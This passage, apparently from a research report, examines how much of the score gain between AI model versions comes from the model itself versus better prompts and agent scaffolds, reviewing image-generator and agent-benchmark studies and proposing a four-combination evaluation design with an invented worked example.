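which is positive only while ln(θs/k) is less than 1, or in other words while θs is less than e times k, where e is about 2.72. Above that point, users respond to a better generator by making less effort. A better generator makes each unit of effort more productive, which encourages effort, but it also brings the output closer to perfect, which leaves less to gain. The second influence becomes the stronger one once the user's chosen quality passes 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the maximum.

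The following table works this out for a user with a skill of 1 whose generator improves from a capacity of 0.5 to 1:

| | Costly effort (k = 0.4) | Cheap effort (k = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort before and after | 0.45, then 0.92 | 7.8, then 4.6 |
| Quality before and after | 0.20, then 0.60 | 0.98, then 0.99 |
| Model effect | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Prompting effect | +0.24 | −0.01 |

When prompting is burdensome, the user works harder on prompts after the upgrade, and prompting accounts for 60% of the gain. When prompting is easy, the user takes part of the benefit as saved time and works less on prompts, so the prompting effect is negative.

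Jahani and colleagues assume that k is close to zero, since writing another prompt takes little time. Under that assumption, their equations predict less prompting after an upgrade, but participants in both experiments wrote longer prompts. The preprint says that effort rises with capacity, but the version published in *Information Systems Research* says only that it may change. The formula for the prompting effect in the preprint's appendix contains the same term, 1 − ln(θs/k), so it turns negative at the same point.

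The theory's prediction that adapting prompts helps skilled users more has a related problem. The proof requires ln(θs/k) to be greater than 2, where the prompting effect is already negative, so a "larger" effect for skilled users only means a smaller loss. In the copying experiment, the gain from DALL-E 3 shrank from about 0.022 at the bottom of the range of scores to about 0.011 at the top, which fits the theory's prediction that a better generator narrows the differences between users. But the prompting effect showed no clear change across the range, and the estimated benefit was smaller at the top.

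The equations also imply that extra effort always helps the old generator. In the costly-effort example, the new prompts would raise its quality from 0.20 to 0.37, a large part of the total gain, but in the experiment DALL-E 2 gained almost nothing from them. A better-fitting theory would probably need to limit how much detail each generator can use. Jahani and colleagues describe their equations as illustrative, so we can't use them to predict what share of the gain will come from prompting after the next upgrade. The mismatch doesn't affect the measured split, which comes from replay.

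### What changed for regular users

The participants in these experiments had 25 minutes to work on a goal they were given, whereas Lin studied people with long experience who were pursuing their own goals. Midjourney, an image generator, ran for years in a public chat channel where anyone could see the prompts and the resulting images. Lin randomly sampled 500 users who had each submitted at least 50 prompts in each of versions 3, 4, 5 and 6, and studied the change from version 3 to version 4, which came out in November 2022. Many Midjourney users work or have worked in art and design, although others use it for fun.

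Lin compared each user's last 50 prompts before the release with their first 50 after it. Users included fewer words like "realistic" and "detailed", because version 4 made images realistic and detailed by default. They used more words for colours and photographic techniques, which version 4 handled better, and more often wrote complete sentences instead of strings of keywords. So adapting to a better model can also mean dropping instructions that are no longer necessary.

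Lin then ran the version 3 prompts on version 4 and the version 4 prompts on version 3. To compare the pictures, Lin had the language model GPT-4o describe each one and converted the descriptions into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The line from the old pictures (old prompts, version 3) to the new ones (new prompts, version 4) represents the whole change, and Lin measured how far along it each swapped combination fell. New prompts on the old version covered 73% of the distance, and old prompts on the new version covered 20%. The remaining 7% is the interaction between prompts and version.

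Order makes little difference to this split, since the prompts' share is 73% if they come first and 80% if they come second. But the split measures how much the content of the pictures changed, not how much better they became. Suppose a user asks version 3 for castles and version 4 for cats. Running the cat prompts on version 3 would produce cats, so Lin's method would attribute most of the change to the prompts, even if version 3 drew terrible cats and version 4 drew excellent ones. Lin sometimes calls the 73% a share of "output improvements", which is a stronger claim than the method supports.

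This also explains why the 73% is consistent with Jahani and colleagues' finding that new prompts hardly improved the scores of an old generator, DALL-E 2. A new prompt can easily change what an old generator draws without making the result better.

Lin also differs in having no randomly chosen group that stayed on version 3. Each user's prompts would have changed somewhat anyway as they started new projects or as Christmas approached, and the method counts those changes as part of the prompts' contribution. Lin also takes the positive separate contributions as evidence that AI and human input are complements, but substitutes can have positive separate effects too. The relevant figure is therefore the 7% interaction. Because it is an interaction in content, it doesn't show that the new version made good prompting more valuable.

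Lin's paper also examines how users adjust their prompts from one picture to the next. Using a statistical model of this search, Lin estimated that people would need 313% more prompts to get equally good results if they had to fix their list of prompts before seeing any pictures. This estimate is about learning to use any one generator, not about the split between old and new versions, but it does suggest that a single attempt with each prompt would miss much of what experienced users can achieve.

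### Text, code and agents

Jahani and colleagues studied one upgrade of one type of AI and say that research is still needed on text, programming and science. There are reasons to expect prompting to account for a larger share of the gain in these areas, and reasons to expect a smaller one. A chatbot keeps the earlier conversation, so a user whose first prompt was poor can correct the result instead of starting again. That could make the wording of any single prompt less important. It is also harder to replay a conversation on a new model than a single prompt, because the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after a different one.

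Code often has a fixed goal, such as passing a set of tests, which makes writing it look more like copying a picture than designing a logo. By Jahani and colleagues' account, prompting should therefore matter a good deal. But a program graded only as pass or fail can't improve in small steps, as a copy of a picture can. A better prompt might have no visible effect on most problems and turn failure into success on a few, so the average gain would depend on how many problems are near the limit of what the model can do.

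These experiments resemble the use of agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools, even less. Neither study involved a scaffold, and in both, the generator worked almost entirely from text that people wrote, whereas an agent works mostly from other text, including its own plans and tool output. A stronger agent may also recover from vague instructions that would have made a weaker one fail, in which case the old prompts would work nearly as well as new ones.

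It is also unclear what the results imply about people who prompt for a living. In the preprint by Jahani and colleagues, participants who often programmed or often used generative AI did slightly worse on average at the copying task than the others. This is only a correlation among people recruited online, who had at most 25 minutes with the generator. Professional evaluators may spend weeks on a single model, and neither study shows whether the prompting effect keeps growing over that time or levels off after the first few attempts.

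## How much do prompts and scaffolds move the scores of AI agents?

Someone evaluating an agent can adjust more than someone writing prompts for an image generator, including the tools, the way the model plans and the checks on its work. In comparisons published in 2026, replacing the scaffold changed a single model's score by 1 to 28 percentage points. It also changed the measured gain from one model to another, in one case from 24 points to 58. Almost all of these studies changed the prompts, tools and software together, so their figures measure the effect of the whole scaffold rather than of wording alone.

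### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In June 2026 Jason Starace, an independent researcher, published *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a test of five models in each of three scaffolds. GAIA's questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. Starace used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, and gave each model three attempts at every question.

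The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between deciding what to do and doing it. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model writes the plan as planner, acts on it as actor, and checks the answer as rater, sending it back if it looks wrong.

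This table shows how many points separated each model's best scaffold from its worst:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held at level 1 but not at level 2, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. The results don't show that sensitivity grows with ability either, since GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct score at level 2 and the smallest gap between its best and worst scaffolds. Its gaps may even be due to chance, because noise alone can produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores, and no two of its scaffolds differed significantly.

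The comparison behind the 28-point gap is seriously flawed because the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores at level 2 differed by only 1 point between the two scaffolds with identical tools, so most of the 28 points could come from the tools. The number of tool calls fits this explanation, since paging through websites in a browser takes more steps than reading search results, and agents at level 2 made 22 calls per attempt with ReAct, against 9 and 6 with the others. Better tools are a legitimate part of elicitation, but this gap is weak evidence about the effect of planning or prompts.

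Technical errors also ended 314 attempts by Claude models, when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. Most of these errors occurred on the two more structured scaffolds, and they ended 43 of Opus's 258 level 2 attempts with planner-actor-rater. The table excludes the affected attempts. Counting them as failures halves Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. Excluding them assumes that they would have gone as well as the rest. That is doubtful, because the errors arose after the software had trimmed earlier material from a conversation, and hard questions probably produce longer conversations. The true gap is more likely to be between 14 and 28 points.

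Starace had also planned to leave the models' reasoning modes on, but switched them off to control costs. A model that reasons at length before acting may do much of the planner's work itself, so the gaps could well be smaller in normal use.

### From levels to gains

Because every model ran in every scaffold, Starace's results also show how the gain from a weaker to a stronger model depends on the scaffold. These are the level 2 scores, again without the attempts that errors ended:

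| | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 55.8% | 24.4 points |
| Planner-actor-rater | 50.7% | 83.7% | 33.0 points |
| Planner-then-executor | 24.5% | 82.4% | 57.9 points |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since those scaffolds had the same tools. The gain differs by 25 points between them, and almost all of that comes from Haiku, which did far worse when it had to follow a plan written in advance. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the standard error of this difference is about 5 or 6 points, so it is probably not due to chance. Counting the errors as failures reduces the difference to 16 points. The scaffolds may differ because planner-then-executor has no step for repairing a bad plan, while the rater in the other scaffold can trigger a new one.

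So a scaffold can inflate a measured gain by working poorly for the weaker model, even if it gives the stronger one no particular advantage. An evaluator who gave each model its best scaffold would have chosen planner-actor-rater for both and measured a gain of 33 points.

If an evaluator had tested Haiku with ReAct and later Opus with planner-actor-rater, and published only those two scores, the gain would be 52.3 points. Switching the model first adds 24.4 points, or 47% of the gain, and then switching the scaffold adds 27.9. Switching the scaffold first adds 19.3 points, and then switching the model adds 33.0, or 63%. The 8.6-point difference between the two orders is the interaction between model and scaffold. The scaffold's share is large in either order, even though Haiku and Opus are much further apart than most successive releases. However, that share includes the effect of the difference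 in tools.

Sonnet and Opus are closer in ability, and the pattern for them depends on how hard the questions are. At level 1, Opus beat Sonnet by 17 points with ReAct but by only 2 and 4 with the structured scaffolds. At level 2, it won by 3 or 4 points with ReAct and by 9 and 11 with the structured scaffolds. A good scaffold seems to have made up for using the weaker model on easy questions, where both models were getting close to their highest scores, and to have helped the better model more on harder ones. These differences are uncertain, however. Starace's statistical model, which pooled the two levels, found no significant difference between the scaffolds' effects on Sonnet and Opus.

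### Ready-made scaffolds on everyday tasks

A larger and more recent comparison, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller effects. In November 2026, the researchers ran 12 models in five scaffolds, for a total of 53,100 attempts at 100 everyday tasks such as arranging appointments and checking bills. They left out one of the 60 combinations because it would have required modifying a scaffold. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds.

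Averages over many models can hide differences in gains, but the individual scores make it possible to check. This table gives the gain in points for four pairs of models:

| | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.4 | 42.3 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 17.4 |
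| Muse Wonder 1.0 to Muse Wonder Full | 11.3 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 9.7 | −4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 to GPT-6 Astra | 2.4 | 4.3 | −0.6 | 4.7 | −7.6 |

The scaffold makes little proportional difference to the gain of about 40 points, but it changes the smaller gains substantially, and in two rows it can reverse which model scores higher. Gains between a developer's successive models are often this small. Some of the variation is noise, since a configuration's score typically varied by about 2 points between attempts, but that is too little to explain the 19-point swing between Pi and Claude Code in the Muse row.

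Gains also varied with the reasoning setting. Averaged over scaffolds, Claude Opus 5.5 led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 8.5 points at the lowest level of reasoning effort, 14.6 at the middle level and 4.0 at the highest. Sonnet's score rose by 19 points from the lowest level to the highest.

Scaffolds may have mattered less here than on GAIA for two reasons. All five are finished products that many people use, so the comparison has no deliberately plain baseline. Koc and colleagues also ran each one with its default settings, without tuning it to any model. Their result therefore applies to choosing between ready-made scaffolds, and a team that spent weeks adapting one to a particular model might gain considerably more.

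Some of the differences that did appear are due to strict grading, which passed an attempt only if it met every requirement. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that all the guests could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported the choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because it didn't name the files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored all the tasks without the requirements about sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place among the scaffolds to first. An instruction to reread the request before answering might have had a similar effect.

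### Scaffolds and models on a public leaderboard

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). In their data, scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. The leaderboard usually runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for the benchmark.

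Their method is a regression, which estimates how much of the variation in scores each factor can account for. They started with this equation:

logit(score) = constant + b × log(cost) + benchmark effect + error

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The benchmark effect adjusts for some benchmarks being harder than others. Cost and benchmark together gave an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that they accounted for about 52% of the variation after a penalty for the number of terms in the equation. Gundlach and colleagues found that adding a term for each scaffold to the original equation raised this figure more than adding a term for each model instead.

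The equation holds cost constant, so the result describes performance at a given price. Stronger models usually cost more to run. If a model scores 10 points higher and costs ten times as much, the cost term can account for much of that advantage, leaving less for the model term to explain. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities may be willing to pay whatever the best performance costs, and so needs a comparison of scores that aren't adjusted for cost.

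The equation can also fit the effects of scaffolds more flexibly than those of models. Most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so each has a term that can fit that benchmark closely. Each model has a single term for all the benchmarks, so if it is excellent at programming and poor at browsing, the term can capture only its average effect, and the rest of its contribution goes unexplained.

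How much a scaffold appears to help also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared most scaffolds with the leaderboard's general-purpose one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They acknowledge that many scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. The regression's estimate of how much scaffolds matter depends on which scaffolds are in the data, but not on which one serves as the reference point. If a general-purpose scaffold appears on nearly every benchmark, scaffolds look more important when it is weak, because the specialised ones have more to add.

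Scaffolds differed more in cost than in accuracy. On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the scaffold sometimes achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so the largest savings from changing scaffolds matched about two years of that progress. Costs varied much less among the finished products in *ShellBench*, from an average of $0.29 per attempt with the cheapest scaffold to $0.53 with the most expensive.

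Gundlach and colleagues describe their work as a first pass, and they had Claude Opus carry out and review the analysis under their guidance. Their study is good evidence that scaffolds can greatly affect efficiency, but weaker evidence that scaffolds matter more than models do.

### What a share of variance leaves out

Some of the disagreement comes from reporting results as shares of variance, which depend on how much the tested models differ. In *ShellBench*, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 0.4%, and their interaction, including noise, for 4.0%. But the 12 models included some very weak ones. Among the five highest-scoring models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the scaffold's rose to 16.5%, even though the scaffolds were the same.

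In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, false beliefs, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The scaffold again explained a tiny share of the variation in scores, 0.5%, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark.

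One of the scaffolds behind that 0.5% had a large effect. Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, while ReAct and a scaffold with several agents each lowered it by a negligible 0.8 points. The share is still small because each answer is scored as either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation among such outcomes comes from the questions and from chance. If 75% of answers are safe, the variance of a single outcome is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The averages of the four setups, at 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points relative to answering directly, have a variance of about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5% of the total. On the same scale, two scaffolds 28 points apart, like Opus's on GAIA, would explain only about 9%. *ShellBench* averaged hundreds of attempts before calculating its shares, which removed most of the variation among single outcomes, so its 0.4% and Gringras's 0.5% measure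 different things.

Most of map-reduce's effect seems to come from a change in the question. This scaffold splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered an open question. Gringras found that switching from multiple choice to open answers was enough to raise the safety score by 19.6 points on the sycophancy benchmark and 4.8 on the bias benchmark, while scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 9.2. These differences include the effect of grading, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. In a follow-up where each copy received the whole question, scaffolding made almost no difference within a given format. Models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 with or without it in multiple choice, and 837 with it and 843 without it in open format.

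It makes sense that scaffolds would do little here, because a model can answer these questions in one step and tools and planning add nothing. An agent that has to search the web, by contrast, can't start without the right software. Even on the safety benchmarks, the averages hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8 points, and these changes largely cancel out in an average.

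### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that rankings stay stable across scaffolds while absolute scores become harder to predict. Gundlach and colleagues, however, found that rankings changed substantially on most benchmarks. On GAIA, two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in one scaffold tended to do worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, perhaps because developers can train models together with their own software.

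These findings answer different questions. To make testing cheaper, Ndzomga asked whether results on a few tasks could predict how agents would rank on the whole benchmark. They could, even for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. The best tasks for this were those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, presumably because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to separate agents. Using only these mid-difficulty tasks cut the number of tasks by 44–70%. Ndzomga ranked complete agents, each a model together with its scaffold. Such a ranking can be easy to predict from a few tasks even if the same models would rank differently in other scaffolds.

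Whether a scaffold changes the ranking of models also depends on how far apart they are in ability. In *ShellBench*, no scaffold put GPT-6 Luna above GPT-6.1 Sol, but the order of the top three models changed with the scaffold.

### Small changes to the question

Scores can also fall when the evaluator requires consistently correct answers, even without a scaffold. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all versions in a family.

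The top five models scored within about 2 points of each other on single tries, but their scores on the stricter standard of consistency ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. A gain that looks negligible on one standard can therefore be substantial on another. These results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. A related version of a question can also be slightly harder, not just differently worded, so prompting does not explain all of the fall in scores.

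Agents' scores also vary with how success is counted across repeated attempts. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of individual attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks, and in all three on 48.8%. A company that wants a dependable assistant will care most about the 48.8%. The 75.1% may be more relevant to a misuse evaluation, since an attacker can often try again.

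### Older estimates and compute-equivalent gain

In 2024 METR reported that OpenAI's post-training had raised an agent's success rate on METR's tasks from 5% to 30%, and that METR's own work on the agent then raised it to 38%. The second increase was not statistically significant. How much of the total gain comes from elicitation depends on whether post-training counts as part of the model. An outside evaluator, who receives the model already post-trained, would attribute 25 of the 33 points to the model and 8 to elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues found a much larger effect of scaffolding, 29 points, but they compared a simple scaffold with the best public one, which had won a public competition.

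Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Let S(C) be the score of a plain model trained with compute C. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with C₀ to s, one finds the compute C₁ at which a plain model would also score s:

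S(C₁) = s, and the compute-equivalent gain is C₁/C₀

If a plain model scores 40% and one with ten times the compute scores 50%, a scaffold that lifts the first model to 50% has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of about 10 for LATS, a scaffold that explores several possible courses of action. They also cite gains of 10 to 100 for some techniques in the 2023 study.

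The unit is useful because it expresses an improvement from elicitation as progress in models. But it depends on knowing how plain scores rise with compute, and where that curve is nearly flat, an improvement of a point or two converts into a very large factor. The unit also assigns one number to an effect that can differ between models. On GAIA at level 2, switching from ReAct to planner-then-executor raised Opus's score by 27 points and lowered Haiku's by 7, which would be a gain well above 1 for Opus and below 1 for Haiku.

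Elicitation also affects METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of progress in agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in that paper and less on the others. It treats the results as lower bounds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon had been doubling about every four months.

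At that rate, a scaffold that doubled only the newest model's horizon would look like four months of extra progress. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the few engineer-weeks behind the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how much elicitation the new tasks need. When a task takes a person several days, testing each new prompt is slow and expensive, and it is harder to tell whether the model or the setup caused a failure.

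## How could the split be run on a capability evaluation?

To divide a gain between the model and the prompts, evaluators also need to test the new model with the old prompts and the old model with the new prompts, which ordinary evaluations don't do. These extra tests take computing but little staff time, because the prompts already exist. Nobody appears to have published results for all four combinations of model and prompts on a test of a dangerous capability. The nearest published experiments used chess puzzles, programming tasks and questions about logical inference.

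### Running the four combinations

Before the new model arrives, the evaluators save the prompts and scaffold they tuned for the old model, along with the tools, token limit and reasoning setting. They also make sure they can still run the old model later, which may be the hardest part for an outside evaluator with temporary access. Finally, they set aside test tasks that nobody who writes prompts will see. The tasks from the old model's final test may not qualify, because evaluators often read the transcripts of failed runs, and what they learn can influence the next prompts.

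When the new model arrives, the team tunes prompts for it on the development set and logs its elicitation effort in staff hours, prompt versions tried and computing used. At fixed points, such as the end of each week, it saves the current prompts. It runs the saved prompts on the test tasks only after all the tuning is over, so that test scores can't influence the tuning.

The evaluators then run all four combinations on the test tasks over the same few days, in mixed order, with several attempts at each task. Reusing the old model's score from last year would save money, but it would count the effects of any other changes since then as part of the gain. The websites an agent visits may have changed, for example, or the program that grades its answers. The old model may also behave differently, because companies can serve the same model with different limits on how much text it reads, or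 with its numbers stored less precisely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this can change what the model can do.

They also have to decide what counts as part of the prompts. If the new scaffold has a web browser and twice the token limit, the prompting effect will include the benefit of both. That is fine if the reader wants the total contribution of elicitation. To measure the effect of the wording alone, the evaluators have to keep the tools and limits the same, which is easy to get wrong. The plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* specified identical tools for all three scaffolds, but Starace ran the simplest one with its own standard tools.

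### When an old prompt breaks on a new model

Old prompts sometimes fail on a new model for trivial reasons. Suppose the old instructions tell the agent to mark its commands in a particular way, and the new model's interface rejects the marks. The new model would then score zero with the old prompts, and the evaluators would calculate a large negative model effect. That figure would correctly describe the drop a company would see if it swapped models without checking anything, but it wouldn't measure the new model's abilities.

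METR's elicitation guidelines help with this problem by sorting failures into three kinds. Evaluators should repair spurious failures, even during the final test, and leave real ones as they are. A tradeoff, the third kind, has an easy fix for the task at hand that may cause trouble on other tasks. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would solve that problem but might cause careless mistakes elsewhere. METR allows evaluators either to fix tradeoffs during the final test, as if they were spurious, or to work on them using the development tasks and count whatever failures remain.

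METR wrote these rules for finding one model's full ability. When evaluators compare four combinations of model and prompts, each repair also changes how much of the gain is credited to the model and how much to the prompts. If they fix tradeoffs only when the new model runs with its own prompts, the improvement will look like a prompting effect. They therefore need to choose one rule in advance and apply it to all four combinations. For the old prompts on the new model, it makes sense to report two scores, one with the prompts untouched and one with only the spurious failures repaired. The repaired score is the better basis for estimating the model effect.

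### A worked example

Suppose a team has done all this and obtained the following scores, in percent, on the same unseen tasks. The numbers are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old prompts | 40 | 52 |
| New prompts | 42 | 64 |

The total gain is 24 points, from 40 to 64. Switching to the new model adds 12 points with the old prompts (40 to 52) and 22 with the new ones (42 to 64). Switching to the new prompts adds 2 points on the old model and 12 on the new one. The interaction is 64 − 52 − 42 + 40 = 10 points, which is how much more the two changes add together than the sum of what each adds alone. Averaging each effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made gives Shapley values of 17 points for the model and 7 for the prompts.

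Suppose also that the team spent two weeks on the old prompts and six weeks on the new ones, starting from the same plain prompts each time. With the prompts the team had saved after two weeks, the new model scores 58, so 6 of the 24 points come from the four extra weeks. If the team counts the change of model before the change of prompts, 12 points come from the new model, 6 from prompts that took as long to write as the old ones but suit the new model better, and 6 from the extra work.

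Unequal effort can also inflate the interaction. If the two-week copy scores 41 on the old model, the interaction at equal effort is 58 − 52 − 41 + 40 = 5 points. That is half the original figure, and the other half appeared during the extra four weeks. Someone who saw only the four scores in the table might conclude that the new model responds unusually well to good prompting, when part of the reason is that three times as much effort went into prompting it.

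Most teams would probably start from the old prompts instead of plain ones, because the old prompts already score 52 on the new model. The new prompts would then contain eight weeks of work, and the team would have to log all eight weeks.

### The nearest published experiments

In the most detailed experiment of this kind, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles. Every model began with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. Six programs then searched for better prompts for each model, by rewriting the instructions, adding solved examples or both. For seven of the models, the researchers took the best prompt and ran it unchanged on the others. (For the eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, the best prompt was still the original sentence.)

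Of the 49 pairings of a model with another model's prompt, 31 did better than the plain instruction, 16 did worse and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave its own model the largest gain of any tuned prompt, but made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a weak player that can only choose from a list of legal moves, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while prompts tuned for DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3% with the best tuning program. So a model's own prompts aren't always the best available for it, just as the old model in the example scores 42 with the new prompts and 40 with its own.

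Prompts borrowed from other models usually help a model less than its own prompt does. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) compares the two for four models on four kinds of programming task. A model's own prompt raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and prompts made for other models raised it by 1.3. The difference varied by task. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, borrowed prompts added 2.7 points and a model's own added 3.6, but on Input Prediction, borrowed prompts subtracted 0.7 points and a model's own added 3.5. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) covers every pairing of 11 models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and found that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average.

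These results make a positive interaction plausible, since prompts that suit one model often suit another less well. But the effects are mostly a few points and come from short tasks. Dangerous-capability tests often involve an agent working through dozens of steps, with prompts that professionals spent weeks on. Lesort and colleagues also mostly paired models from different developers. Prompts may transfer better between successive models from the same company, which would make the interaction smaller.

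### Four kinds of gain

Even when all the scores are known, "the gain from the old model to the new one" can mean several things. Each row of this table uses the worked example. The last row also uses two more invented scores, for novices with one afternoon, who get 31% from the old model and 45% from the new one.

| Gain | Calculation | Points | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompts | 52 − 40, or 64 − 42 | 12 or 22 | What happens if someone replaces the model and nothing else? |
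| Equal effort | 58 − 40 | 18 | How much more does the new model offer for the same amount of tuning? |
| Best against best | 64 − 42 | 22 | How far has the highest known score risen? |
| Specified user | 45 − 31 | 14 | How much more could this kind of person achieve? |

The 24-point gain that the team would have published matches none of these. It compares a score reached after six weeks of work with one reached after two, and it uses a score of 40 for the old model, although the team has since obtained 42 from it.

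The choice can change which model is ahead. With the plain instruction in the chess experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.7% of the puzzles and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3%, so Luna led by 5.4 points on the same prompts. Tuning didn't help Luna, but it raised Flash Lite to 33.9%, giving Flash Lite a 2.2-point lead when comparing each model's best score. Taking the highest of several test scores slightly overstates Flash Lite's performance, but four of the six programs raised it above Luna's best score, so the reversal probably isn't due to chance.

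Equal effort is the most useful of the four for someone tracking progress over several models, because the trend won't bend upwards just from growth in the evaluation team. It is also the hardest to define. Two teams may work equal hours with very different amounts of computing power, and if the same people tune for both models, they bring what they learned from the old model to the new one. METR's guidelines suggest another way to make effort equal, which is to continue until evaluators have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if fixing failures keeps exposing new ones. Two evaluations that follow this rule are equally thorough, even if one takes a week and the other a month. Evaluators should choose their definition of equal effort before they see the scores.

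The best-against-best gain is always provisional. The 22 points in the example would shrink if somebody found a prompt that brought the old model to 50. Few people have a reason to keep looking for better prompts for an old model once a better model is available, so old models' best scores are likely to be further below what those models can achieve than new models' scores are, at least when the new models have received as much attention. This would make best-against-best gains too large.

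Evaluators can't work out the gain for a specified user from the four scores, because professionals wrote all the prompts. AISI points out that malicious users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing they can afford. Subject knowledge helps a user both write a good prompt and recognise a good answer. Evaluators could recruit people who match the specified user and randomly assign them to the old or new model, as Jahani and colleagues did with image generators. A cheaper method is to limit professionals to the time, tools and computing that such a user would have, but experts find it difficult to write prompts as though they didn't know their subject.

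### Curves of score against effort

A single split describes the gain at the point where the team stopped. If the team saves its prompts regularly, it can instead plot each model's score against the effort spent on it. The next table gives these scores for the worked example, with two possible results if the team had later spent four more weeks on the old model.

| Weeks of tuning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
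| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model | 41 | 53 | 58 | 64 |
| Old model, if progress slows | 30 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Old model, if progress continues | 30 | 35 | 40 | 54 |

After two weeks the gain is 18 points in both cases. After six weeks it is 20 if the old model's progress slowed and 10 if it continued. In the second case, much of the new model's apparent advantage was that it responded to tuning faster, and users of the old model could already have had a good part of that advantage by tuning for longer. The four original scores are the same in both cases, so an evaluator could not tell from them which case applied.

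The curves also show how much prompt tuning the new model saves. With plain prompts it scores 41, slightly more than the old model scored after two weeks of tuning. For a dangerous capability, this may matter more than the gain in points, because people who would never have spent two weeks on prompts can now reach the same score immediately.

The slope at the end of the curve also helps show whether more work would have raised the score. The new model gained 5 points in its second week and then 6 over the next four, an average of 1.5 a week. The score was still rising, so 64 is only a lower bound. A flat curve would be better evidence that the team was near the limit of the methods it tried, but a different team might still have found a method that raised the score.

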